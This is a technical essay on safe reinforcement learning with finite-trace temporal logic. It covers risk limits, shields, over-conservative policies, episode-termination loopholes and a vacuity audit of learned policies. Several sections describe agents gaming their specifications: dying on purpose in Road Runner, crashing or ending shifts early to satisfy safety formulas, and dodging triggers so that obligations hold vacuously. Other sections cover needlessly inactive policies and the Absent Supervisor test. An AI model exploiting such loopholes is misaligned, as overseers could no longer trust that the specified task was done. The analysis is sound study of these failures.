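Engineers often combine a task reward with a limit on risk. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, maximise expected reward while a temporal formula holds with at least a chosen probability in every episode. With G ¬collision as the formula, the problem becomes

maximise expected reward, subject to P(no collision) ≥ 1 − δ

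Suppose the courier can make one trip per shift, for an average reward of 1. The only route carries a collision risk of 0.02, staying in the dock carries none, and δ is 0.01. If it makes the trip with probability q, its collision risk is 0.02q and its expected reward is q. The constraint requires 0.02q ≤ 0.01, so q can be at most 0.5.

| Policy | Collision risk per shift | Allowed | Expected reward |
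|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0.02 | No | 1 |
| Toss a coin each shift | 0.01 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | Yes | 0 |

A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so it can't toss a coin and has to stay. Over 1,000 shifts, the coin-tossing robot has 10 collisions on average, compared with 20 for the robot that always goes, but only because it makes half as many trips. Each trip still has a 2% risk of collision, and a hospital that considers that risk unacceptable might well object to both robots.

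A small change in the limit δ can determine whether a deterministic robot may leave the dock. It must stay there on every shift at δ = 0.019, but it may go on every shift at δ = 0.02. At δ = 0, no robot may go if the route carries any risk.

The answer also changes if there is a slower route with a risk of 0.5% and a value of 0.6. The deterministic robot should then take the slower route on every shift. A robot that can randomise should take the fast route a third of the time and the slower one otherwise, which brings its risk to exactly the 1% limit and its average value to about 0.73. A deterministic robot has to stay inactive only if every useful action exceeds the risk limit.

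Aksaray and colleagues use a constraint that requires a drone to complete pick-up and delivery tasks that arrive periodically, so a drone that stayed on the ground would violate it. The drone earns its reward by flying over areas worth monitoring.

### What shields change

A shield is a program that monitors an agent and blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues compute one in advance from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. They set up a game between the system and the environment, and find the states from which the system can always prevent a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are sure to keep the system in those states.

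This makes the shield act early. The water tank holds 100 litres, but the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must stay open for at least three seconds and may let in 2 litres per second. The shield also opens the valve when the level is too low, so it can force an action when inaction would lead to a violation.

A parked courier is in no such danger, so the shield does not intervene. This is by design. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a classical shield never blocks an agent that already satisfies the safety specification.

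The incentive to work has to come from somewhere else, usually the reward. In a slippery grid world from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield keeps the agent out of lava, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The shielded agent earned high rewards early in training. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also blocks actions after which the agent could no longer meet its liveness requirements. Such a shield might stop a courier from entering a storeroom that is about to lock for good, but it wouldn't make the courier leave its dock. Georgescu and colleagues say that the shield keeps liveness achievable but doesn't enforce it.

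Deadlines are an exception because a requirement such as "deliver within 30 minutes" fails at a definite moment. This makes it a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) correct an agent's movements so that it reaches required places on time, such as a charger it must visit periodically. Their method compares the time left with the longest time the journey could take. Suppose a charger is 80 m away and the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, but disturbances can slow it by 0.2 m/s. The journey could take 100 seconds, so the robot must set off with at least 100 seconds left.

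If a shield removes all risk of collision from deliveries, a courier that maximises P_sat no longer has that reason to prefer parking, but it still has no reason to prefer working. If deliveries carry some unavoidable risk, a classical shield will keep the courier in the dock, because that is the only way to guarantee that it never has a collision.

Shields that tolerate a little risk are harder to build. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* explains that existing versions, which judge each action locally, don't guarantee any overall level of safety. It also finds that no safe shield is maximally permissive when the safety requirement is a probability. For example, when the coin-tossing courier sets out, a shield that observes only its actions can't distinguish it from a courier that always goes. Letting both go would allow the second to exceed the 1% limit, while blocking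 both would stop a courier that was within it.

### Agents that learned to do little

In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) trained agents directly on temporal formulas, using recorded episodes from a grid world with bombs and goals. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the formula counted in training. Under G ¬bomb, a Decision Transformer (a model that predicts actions from the sequence of earlier events) kept hitting bombs at weights up to 0.4. At 0.6 it never hit a bomb but also never reached a goal, which Ansarifard and colleagues call "overly conservative". At 0.8 it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal.

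A repeat of the experiment used G ¬bomb ∧ F goal. At a weight of 0.6, the agent again avoided the bombs and never reached a goal, but its satisfaction rate was 0%, compared with 100% under G ¬bomb. The liveness clause didn't correct the behaviour at that weight, but it made the failure visible in the score.

A second type of model, the Trajectory Transformer, satisfied G ¬bomb in 49.9% of episodes at its best setting and reached a goal in 2.7%. About 47% of its episodes therefore satisfied the formula without reaching a goal.

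Georgescu and colleagues combined a temporal formula with a cost limit. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies, and the safety clause G ¬(oxygen = 0) requires that it never run out of oxygen. Two standard methods that limit expected cost, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, satisfied the clause in every training episode but scored only about 20 points. Agents with shields also satisfied it every time and scored between 224 and 377. The specification also required the submarine to reach divers eventually, but the success measure left this out because a shield can't enforce it, so the two cautious methods had perfect success rates.

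Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, used cost limits and no temporal formulas. They tested eleven methods in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with the cost limit at zero. In Car Goal, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal among hazards. Some of the results were:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 6.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 |
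| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.29 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.89 |
| C-TRPO | 89% | −2.1 |

The safer methods achieved almost nothing, but the car probably wasn't standing still. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that stopping is a known safe end state for this robot, so a stationary car should have had almost no violations. It would also have scored about zero, because the reward in this task depends mainly on progress towards the goal. A negative score suggests that the car moved away from the goal.

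Car Circle is a clearer example of needless caution. CPO and SB-TRPO each completed 99% of episodes there without a violation, but CPO earned an average reward of 0.96, while SB-TRPO earned 7.5. In a hopping task with a speed limit, neither C-TRPO nor CPO exceeded the limit, but C-TRPO earned 4.2, while CPO earned 880. C-TRPO's hopper may have fallen over at once, which normally ends the episode in this task.

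### Why training settles on inactivity

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how CPO can get stuck even when a safe and rewarding policy exists. The agent can enter a state in which one action is safe and leads to a reward, while another risks a cost. As long as the policy is unsafe, each CPO update cuts the cost as far as it can. Entering the state less often or choosing the safe action more often lowers the cost, but entering more often never does. The probability of entering therefore never rises above its starting value, so an agent that initially enters half the time can earn at most half the best possible return. A courier trained this way might learn to drive safely but never leave its dock more often than it did at the start.

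Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty from the reward and increase the penalty's weight while the cost exceeds its limit. With a limit of zero, the cost can never fall below the limit, so the weight can never decrease. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, find that heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in cautious behaviour and discourage it from exploring risky but rewarding states.

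SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in cost (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. In Car Goal, one of the harder tasks, it was more productive than CPO but had a violation in about a third of episodes.

### Inaction as a fallback

Inaction is sometimes the right response. A courier robot whose sensors fail in a crowded corridor should stop, and a specification that penalised it for stopping would be dangerous. Being able to stop can also allow a robot to do useful work. One safety filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* simulates what would happen after a proposed action and allows the action if the robot could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time.

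Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, compare a learning agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands again, and gradually hovers for longer, always keeping a safe landing within reach. Their agent likewise stays within a region it believes to be safe, which grows as it learns about its surroundings. A separate temporal formula specifies its goal. They acknowledge that enforcing safety during learning can limit exploration.

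A fallback of this kind interrupts work when there is a reason to stop. A policy that never starts work can be defended only if no sufficiently safe way of working exists. That holds for the one-route courier if its policy must be deterministic, but not for the cautious Seaquest agents. When Georgescu and colleagues made oxygen deplete faster than the original model assumed, the CPO and PPO-Lagrangian agents still never ran out of oxygen, and scored 20 and 22 points. Two shielded agents whose model allowed for the change also never ran out, but scored 59 and 76.

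## Ending the episode early

A courier robot parked in its dock can still violate G ¬collision if people sometimes walk into it before the shift ends. A robot that can end the shift itself can satisfy the formula by doing so before any collision, because in LTLf "always" covers only the steps up to the end of the trace.

### Short episodes and safety clauses

Suppose the courier accepts no jobs and has a 1% chance of a collision at every step, whether or not it moves. If the steps are independent, the probability that it satisfies φ over n steps is 0.99ⁿ.

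| Steps | P_sat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.951 |
| 30 | 0.740 |
| 100 | 0.366 |

A robot that ends its shift after five steps does far better than one that stays for 100. To match it, the second robot would have to cut its risk per step from 1% to about 0.05%. Discounting widens the gap. If the reward comes at the end and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the short shift is worth about 0.904 and the long one 0.134.

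The same holds for every safety clause of this kind. Every prefix of a collision-free trace is also collision-free, so extra steps can only lower the probability of satisfying G ¬collision. Extra steps cannot lower the probability of satisfying a goal such as F deliver, because nothing that happens after a delivery can undo it. Suppose the formula is φ ∧ F deliver and each delivery takes 30 steps. To maximize P_sat, the robot now has to stay for 30 steps and then stop immediately, which gives a P_sat of 0.740. Staying for a second delivery would lower it to 0.547.

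The timing of the reward can reverse the preference for short episodes. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) add rewards from LTLf formulas to an agent's ordinary reward, and give them at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. With a reward of 1 per step for G ¬collision and no discounting, the courier's expected total reward from the formula is 62.8 for a 100-step shift and only 4.9 for a five-step shift. For tasks that end, they add a proposition, Done, which lets a designer write formulas that give a reward only in the final state. A single reward at the end favors short shifts again. Rewarding φ at every step also has a drawback, because the courier gets no reward from φ while a delivery is pending.

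### Four ways for an episode to end

Whether an agent can exploit any of this depends on what ends the episode.

| Ending | Example | What determines the length | Is the trace complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | Every shift lasts 100 steps | The task | Yes |
| Failure termination | The shift ends if the robot falls over | The agent and its environment | Yes |
| Voluntary stop | The robot can choose to end its shift | The agent | Yes |
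| Time-limit cut-off | The training program stops a longer shift after 100 steps | The training program | No |

A fixed horizon removes the incentive to end an episode early, since no action changes the episode's length. Bacchiani gives every episode a fixed horizon, so early stopping can't explain why the Taxi policies avoided the maintenance condition.

If a failure ends the episode and the formula doesn't cover that failure, an agent can fail deliberately to stop early. The courier's φ forbids collisions but not falls. If a fall ends the shift, a robot that deliberately falls after five steps has a P_sat of 0.951.

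Voluntary stops are normal in business processes, where someone has to decide when a case is finished. In DECLARE, a language for describing such processes with LTLf constraints, a process may end only if the trace so far satisfies every constraint. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, call a constraint "pending" if the trace so far doesn't satisfy it. The DECLARE rule would prevent the courier robot from ending its shift with a parcel on board. The robot could still end it before accepting one, unless the designer adds a clause requiring some work before stopping.

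Models that generate whole episodes can also determine when those episodes end. Ansarifard and colleagues train their models on episodes that finish with an end marker, and treat any trace without the marker as incomplete and unsatisfied. Under G ¬bomb, however, a model could in principle satisfy the formula by producing the marker immediately. Their training objective also rewards imitating recorded episodes, which discourages this.

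A time-limit cut-off creates a different problem. Suppose real shifts last all day, deliveries take 30 steps, and the training program stops each episode after 100 steps. If the program applies the LTLf verdict at the cut-off, every job accepted after step 70 counts as a broken obligation. A robot that can observe the current step will learn to refuse jobs after step 70, even though it could complete them in a real shift.

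### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Hardware engineers encountered this problem in simulation, where a run often stops because the test is over, not because the chip has finished. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, point out that engineers may want different things from such a run. One engineer may want the test to continue until the system has met all its obligations. Another may want to excuse an unmet obligation if it is "the fault of the test" for being too short. The paper defines three views of a truncated trace:

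- The weak view accepts a trace if nothing has gone wrong yet.
- The neutral view is the ordinary finite-trace reading that LTLf uses.
- The strong view accepts a trace only if it already contains everything needed to establish the formula.

The weak and strong views differ in how they treat the empty remainder after the last step. In the weak view every formula holds there, and in the strong view none does. F p holds weakly on every finite trace, because p holds in the remainder even if it never held before. G p never holds strongly on a finite trace, because p would also have to hold in the remainder. Any formula that holds on a trace in the strong view also holds in the neutral view, and any that holds in the neutral view also holds in the weak view. All three views agree on infinite traces.

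The weak view can accept both a formula and its negation. On the trace {dock}, for example, it accepts both F deliver and ¬F deliver because neither has failed yet, while the strong view rejects both.

Three-valued semantics avoids a forced choice between true and false by adding a third verdict. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) works from a definition in which a formula is true on a finite trace if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if every infinite continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise.

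The table applies these definitions to φ = G(accept → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision on three one-step shifts.

| Trace | Weak | Neutral | Strong | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dock}, end | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
| {accept}, end | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected | Undecided |
| {collision}, end | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | False |

The first two shifts are undecided because the robot could still satisfy or violate φ. Only the collision decides the outcome, since no continuation can undo it.

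Each choice creates a different incentive if a designer uses it as a reward and lets the robot end the episode. Under the weak view, the robot can accept a parcel, end the shift and still collect the reward. Eisner and colleagues note that the weak view matches a hardware reset, which cuts off the trace and cancels future obligations. A courier robot that controlled its own reset could therefore cancel any delivery it still had to make. The neutral view prevents this but still rewards a robot that ends its shift immediately, without accepting a parcel. Because φ contains "always", a robot would never be rewarded under the strong view, or under a reward given only for the three-valued verdict "true", so it would have nothing to learn from.

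Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the undecided verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false" in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* The dock trace would be possibly true, and the trace with an accepted job would be possibly false. An engineer can then see that neither verdict is final, but treating "possibly true" as true and "possibly false" as false returns to the neutral view.

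Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, use earlier behaviour to predict what would have happened next. They compare two seven-step traces under G(request → F grant):

| Trace | Requests at steps | Grants at steps | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4 | 3 | Violated |
| Second | 1, 4, 7 | 3, 6 | Satisfied |

The neutral view rejects both traces, and three-valued semantics leaves both undecided. But in the second trace, every earlier grant came two steps after its request, and the last request came too late to be granted before the trace ended. In the first trace, the request at step 4 has already been pending longer than the first request was. The counting method makes its predictions by comparing these waiting times.

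For a time-limit cut-off, this seems fairer than rejecting both traces. It would be risky if the agent chose when to stop, because a courier could make several quick deliveries and then end its shift right after accepting another parcel.

### "Next" at the last step

The last step of a trace has no next step, so the semantics must also define the value of X ("next") there. Bauer and colleagues show that one version of X isn't enough. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or "eventually p" holds at the next step. If p is false at the last step, "eventually p" should be false, so its "next" part must be false. "Always p" means that p holds now and "always p" holds at the next step. If p is true at the last step, "always p" should be true, so its "next" part must be true.

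Finite-trace logics have both a strong next, which is false at the last step, and a weak next, which is true there. *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, defines weak next as "strong next holds, or there is no next step".

An agent that controls when the episode ends can exploit weak next. If the X in G(low → X charge) is weak, a robot can avoid charging by ending the episode as soon as its battery runs low. Strong next prevents this because a low battery on the last step violates the formula.

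Strong next can also make a robot finish a job it has started. *Finite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Roşu, 2016) gives an example in which every step with action *a* must be followed immediately by a step with *a* or *b*. If *a* is "carrying" and *b* is "delivering", the trace can't end while the robot is carrying, because the required next step would be missing. Since the trace must end, the robot has to deliver first. On an infinite trace, it could satisfy the same rule by carrying the parcel forever. The rule still doesn't require the robot to pick up a parcel.

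For prohibitions, strong next can be too strict. One of Bacchiani's formulas for a grid world requires the step after a streak of bomb contacts to be free of contact. Bacchiani uses strong next, so an agent whose streak ends on the last step violates the clause, even though it makes no further contact. In the water tank, a controller that changes mode must stay in the new mode for two more steps. If the new mode starts on either of the last two steps, the controller violates the clause whatever it does, because the trace has too few steps left.

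### An endless patrol in one visit

In LTLf, GF p ("p recurs forever") and FG p ("p eventually holds for good") are both equivalent to "p holds at the last step".

GF p requires that, for every step, p holds at that step or a later one. No step follows the last one, so p must hold there. This is also enough, because the last step comes after all the others.

FG p is satisfied exactly when p holds at the last step of the episode. The formula requires p to hold from some step through to the end, and that step can be the last one.

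Suppose a hospital wants its courier robot to keep checking the pharmacy and writes GF pharmacy. A robot that drives there once and ends the episode satisfies the formula. A fixed horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that spends 99 steps elsewhere and reaches the pharmacy on step 100 also satisfies it.

Yang and colleagues express a standard control task, swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright, as FG up. That formula captures the task over infinite traces, but over finite traces, a pendulum that swings past the top at the last step satisfies it, even if it would have fallen immediately afterwards. A controller that could end the episode would only need to end it at that moment to satisfy the formula.

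With two places to visit, the formula becomes impossible. GF pharmacy ∧ GF laboratory requires the robot to be in both rooms at the last step. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give a similar example with two response clauses:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

On an infinite trace, a and b can alternate forever. On a finite trace, the last a needs a b at the same step or later, and the last b needs an a at the same step or later. The last a and the last b must therefore occur at the same step, which the final clause forbids. A robot trained on this formula in LTLf would fail every episode, and an engineer might blame the learning algorithm instead of the impossible specification.

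### Padding a finished episode

Software built for infinite traces can't process a finished episode directly. A common workaround is to pad the episode with endless extra steps, but someone has to decide which propositions are true in those steps.

One way to extend a finite episode into an infinite trace is to add a proposition called end and, at every step after the episode, make it true and all other propositions false. Another is to repeat the last label forever. The table compares the results for a robot that stays upright for two steps and finishes at the pharmacy, which gives the trace {upright}, {upright, pharmacy}.

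| Formula | LTLf | Padded with end | Last label repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| F pharmacy | True | True | True |
| GF pharmacy | True | False | True |
| G ¬fallen | True | True | True |
| G upright | True | False | True |

During the episode, "upright" and "not fallen" are equivalent. In the padding with end, upright and fallen are both false, so a robot that never falls satisfies G ¬fallen but violates G upright. No episode satisfies a safety clause written as G upright.

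De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali call a formula "insensitive to infiniteness" if padding a trace with end never changes the formula's truth value. The response pattern and F collision both have this property. Negating such formulas or joining them with "and" preserves it, so the courier's φ has it too. De Giacomo and colleagues used a model checker to test the 18 standard DECLARE patterns, and all but one had the property. The exception was meant to forbid b immediately after a, but it uses strong next and so also forbids a trace from ending with a.

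For formulas that lack the property, they give a translation that restores the LTLf meaning. It replaces F p with F(p ∧ ¬end) and G p with G(p ∨ end), so G upright becomes G(upright ∨ end), which the two-step episode satisfies. Some earlier planning researchers skipped this step and treated infinite-trace automata as if they read finite traces, which De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali show is incorrect in general.

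A different drawback of repeating the last label, as Roşu notes, is that it makes a trace that has ended indistinguishable from one that stays in the same state. A courier that ends its shift in the dock after one step produces the same padded trace as one that stays docked forever, so no formula can accept one and reject the other. The end marker distinguishes the two, although φ accepts both. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali consider repetition suitable for propositions that describe a state, and the end marker more natural for actions. For example, if the last label is {deliver}, repetition represents one delivery as infinitely many.

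*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) defines both the repeated trace and the set of all infinite extensions of a finite trace. Three-valued semantics bases its verdict on all these extensions, which avoids choosing one kind of padding but leaves φ undecided on any shift without a collision.

The final state's label also matters when a failure ends the episode. Suppose a collision moves the courier into a terminal state to which the labelling function assigns no propositions. The trace of a crash might then be {near}, {near}, {}, which satisfies G ¬collision. If the risk of collision were 1% per step, about 63% of 100-step shifts would end in a crash, but the measured P_sat would be 1. If the engineer also added a small penalty per step, the courier's best policy would be to crash as soon as possible.

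A program can make the same mistake by reading labels at the wrong moment. Bacchiani requires the monitor to read the label of the state the agent has just entered, not the one it has just left. Otherwise, the program would never read the final state's label, so it would miss a crash or a delivery that ended the episode, and would count the successful delivery as a failure.

In Cart-Pole, a standard task, a cart has to balance a pole. Yang and colleagues write the task as G up, meaning that the pole is always up. Common implementations end the episode when the pole tips too far. If the trace leaves out that last state, the pole is up at every recorded step, and even the worst controller satisfies the formula.

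### A game agent that dies on purpose

Agents learn to exploit such endings when the reward allows it. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a "Score Exploit" in the Atari game Road Runner. Deep RL agents learn to get the player's character killed at a precise moment so that they can repeat part of Level 1. This earns them more points than continuing to Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The paper calls this a local optimum that would never trap a human player.

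The reward in Road Runner is the game's own score, which its designers wrote by hand without a temporal formula. The Road Runner agent restarts part of a level to collect more points, whereas the courier ends its shift to avoid further risk. The exploit would violate a clause such as G ¬lose_life, provided that the trace recorded the lost life before the level restarted.

Road Runner therefore shows that RL agents can learn to fail deliberately when restarting brings more reward, but it doesn't show how they behave under LTLf. Bacchiani's experiments can't show this either, because their episodes have fixed lengths. The prediction that a courier would end its shift early rests on the formula's meaning and the risk calculation, not on an observed case. A direct test would give an agent an action that ends the episode, train it on φ, and compare its episode lengths with those of an agent without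 that action.

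## Measuring vacuity in learned policies

A trained courier robot's satisfaction probability doesn't show whether the robot ever accepted a job. To find out, Bacchiani's September 2026 audit also measures how often a chosen part of the formula mattered on the policy's successful traces, how often it could have mattered in that environment, and how the policy compares with others that succeed equally often. The study applies the audit to agents in nine small environments.

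### A score for one part of a formula

The conditional vacuity score applies the replacement test from model checking to one trace at a time. Let ψ be the part under audit. It matters on a trace if the trace satisfies φ but violates the strengthening of φ for ψ. The score of a policy π is

V_ψ(π) = 1 − Pr[ψ matters on τ | τ ⊨ φ], with τ drawn by running π.

A score of 0 means ψ mattered on every successful trace, and a score of 1 means it mattered on none. A policy that never satisfies φ has no score, because it has no successful traces.

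In the FrozenLake example, the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

To audit reset, replace it with false. The last clause then forbids the agent from ever touching the square act, and the strengthening is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act

Suppose a policy produces these 12 episodes:

| Episodes | What the agent did | Formula | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Reached the goal without touching act | Holds | Holds |
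| 3 | Touched act, then reset, then reached the goal | Holds | Fails |
| 1 | Touched act and reached the goal without visiting reset | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | Fell into a hole | Fails | Fails |

Ten episodes satisfy the formula, and reset mattered in three of them, so V = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If an agent crossed reset without ever touching act, its satisfaction of the formula would still count as vacuous, because nothing required it to visit reset.

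For a response clause audited this way, V is the share of successful traces in which the trigger never occurred. Computing V therefore amounts to running the trigger test that Dokhanchi and colleagues apply to recordings, but only on successful traces.

The result can change completely depending on which part of the clause is audited. Auditing act means replacing it with true, which turns the clause into GF reset. On a finite trace, this requires the episode to end on reset. If the ten successful episodes end on the goal square instead, they all violate this strengthening, and V for act is 0. This score implies that act mattered in all ten episodes, even the seven in which it never held. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent avoids an obligation should audit the response, reset.

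Ten traces also give only a rough estimate. A count of seven in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.93 for the true score. Bacchiani avoids this sampling error by using environments small enough to calculate V exactly.

### The lowest score an environment allows

A policy's environment can force it to have a high V. The environmental floor, V_min(η), is the lowest V any policy can reach while satisfying the formula with probability at least η. The difference between a policy's V and the floor is the vacuity the policy could have avoided.

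Absent Supervisor, one of the audited environments, has a floor that is easy to calculate. It comes from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems. At the start of each episode, a coin toss determines whether a supervisor is present. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a punishment of 30 points, which the agent receives only if the supervisor is there. The designers want the agent to take the long route either way. Bacchiani's formula for it is

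F goal ∧ G(supervisor_absent → ¬punishment)

An agent that always uses the long route and always reaches the goal satisfies the formula in every episode. The last clause can matter only in the half of episodes without a supervisor, so V for punishment is 0.5. No perfect policy can have a lower V, because the agent can't change the coin toss, so V_min(1) = 0.5.

The floor depends on η. At η = 0.9, a policy may fail in a tenth of all episodes. If it fails only when the supervisor is present, 40% of all episodes are successes with the supervisor and 50% are successes without. Its V is then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. This score is lower because the policy has fewer idle successes, although the clause matters no more often than before. A floor is therefore most informative when η is close to the highest satisfaction probability available.

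In small environments, a linear program can find the floor by searching over how often a policy visits each state. In FrozenLake, Bacchiani found a floor of 0 for reset, because one route to the goal passes through act and then reset.

### Comparing equally successful policies

The third measurement, the matched excess, compares a learned policy with others that perform about equally well. Bacchiani groups policies whose satisfaction probabilities lie within 0.02 of each other and whose task returns differ by at most 5% of the possible range. A policy's excess is its V minus the average V of the others in its group.

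Suppose a group has three policies, with vacuity scores of 1, 0 and 0. A policy's excess is its score minus the average score of the others, so the first has an excess of 1 − 0 = 1 and the other two each have an excess of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. When all the policies belong to the same group, the excesses always add up to zero, so a negative excess means only that a policy is less vacuous than its peers are on average. If nearly all policies in a group avoid a trigger, one that avoids it on 90% of its traces can still have a negative excess.

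### How the agents were trained

The learner in the main experiments is tabular Q-learning, which keeps its value estimates in a table. Bacchiani compares three rewards:

- the environment's own task reward, which ignores the formula;
- the sparse acceptance reward;
- the same reward with potential-based shaping.

All three kinds of agent can observe what remains of the formula, so they differ only in what they are rewarded for. Episodes have a fixed length and rewards are undiscounted, which removes two of the influences that can break ties.

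Most results come from 50 runs per reward, each with a different random seed, but Taxi has only five runs and the two larger grids have 28 and 11. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, gives the best achievable value in each environment. Training stops when the agent's estimates match that value or when the episodes run out, so a flat learning curve alone doesn't count as success.

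The maps and task rewards come from standard benchmarks or published work, but Bacchiani wrote many of the temporal formulas for the audit because the sources had none. The trigger in FrozenLake and the maintenance rule in Taxi, for example, are additions to the original games. The results show how learners behave when such a clause is present, not how often designers write one.

### FrozenLake

FrozenLake is the only environment in which the type of reward clearly changed the vacuity of equally successful policies. The two routes in the example have the same task return and the same satisfaction probability.

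| Reward | Average excess for reset | 95% interval | Policies that avoid act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is reconstructed from the reported averages. The grid is deterministic, so a learned policy follows a single path and its V is either 0 or 1. One policy trained on the task reward violated the formula and has no score. If the other 149 form one matched group, these counts reproduce all three averages. For sparse acceptance, the average V is 44/50 = 0.88, the rest of the group averages about 0.643, and the difference is 0.237.

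Training on sparse acceptance produced a policy that avoids the obligation in 88% of runs, compared with 57% for the task reward and 48% for shaping. The gap between the last two is about the size of its standard error, so these runs don't establish a difference between them. Shaping's excess is clearly negative largely because the sparse-acceptance policies raise the group average. About half of the shaped policies still never touch act.

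The sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, so the difference between them must arise during learning. The direction of this difference is partly unexpected, because shaping penalises the courier for accepting a job. In FrozenLake, shaped agents triggered the obligation more often than sparse ones. This may be because an exploring agent that touches act must also find reset before the episode counts as a success. Under the sparse reward, the agent would then tend to be rewarded earlier on the route that avoids act, and would come to prefer it. Shaping gives some feedback before the episode ends, which could weaken this effect.

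The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and training length is another possible one. Sparse runs started with a budget of 3,000 episodes and could continue to 50,000, while shaped runs started with 500 and stopped at 3,000.

Bacchiani repeated the comparison with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with other learning rates and exploration schedules, and with SARSA, a related algorithm that updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of one setting, but they did not cover other maps. The two routes were also equally good by design, so the FrozenLake experiment shows that a reward based on a formula can make an agent favour the idle route in a tie, but not that an agent would give up anything to avoid an obligation.

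When a policy avoids act, engineers also have not seen what it would do if it were forced onto that square. Bacchiani therefore advises them to test it in scenarios where the trigger is certain to occur.

### Clauses with the same role under every reward

In Taxi, an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. The added rule, G(maintenance_flag → F visit_R), requires a visit to a maintenance location after a warning. All 15 policies, five for each reward, completed the task without entering the warning condition, and V for visit_R is 1 for all of them.

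Bacchiani classifies this as "invariance" and explains that the environment already fixes the clause's role. But the audit assigns that label either when all learned policies agree or when the floor shows that they had no alternative. For Taxi, the evidence is agreement. At least three explanations fit it:

- The 22-step episode may be too short for an agent to trigger the warning, visit the maintenance location and still finish the job. The floor would then be 1, and the environment would indeed have forced the result.
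- Avoiding the warning may cost nothing. The floor would then be 0, and the agents would have settled on the idle behaviour although another was available.
- A detour may lower the task return. That would explain the policies trained on the task reward, but not those trained on sparse acceptance, which doesn't depend on the length of the route.

Fifteen runs can't rule out a minority of different policies either. If each run had an 18% chance of producing a policy that triggers the rule, 15 runs would still miss it about one time in 20. With five runs for a single reward, even a 45% chance per run would be missed that often. Taxi is small enough to calculate the floor, which would settle whether the environment forced the result. The distinction affects what an engineer should do, because Bacchiani advises documenting invariant clauses as properties of the environment. If the floor is 0,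 a longer episode or a different learner might produce a taxi that enters the warning condition, and nobody would have tested its response.

OfficeWorld comes from *Reward Machines* (2020), which describes an agent that fetches coffee and mail for an office and breaks any decoration it steps on. Bacchiani audits two parts of the OfficeWorld formula, one of which is the prohibition G ¬decoration. The map lets agents go around the decorations without any disadvantage, so every agent avoided them under every reward. The conclusion that the clause had little effect rests on the map, because V is 0 for every successful policy under a plain prohibition and so can't establish it.

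The other audit concerns the order in which the agent collects the coffee and the mail. Either order is allowed, and the formula joins the two with "or". An agent that uses one order makes the other branch vacuous, so some vacuity is unavoidable and harmless. Across 300 cases (three rewards, 50 seeds and two branches), every policy satisfied the formula with the same task return, and each branch was vacuous in about half the runs. The intervals for the excess include zero under all three rewards, so the reward didn't explain which order an agent chose.

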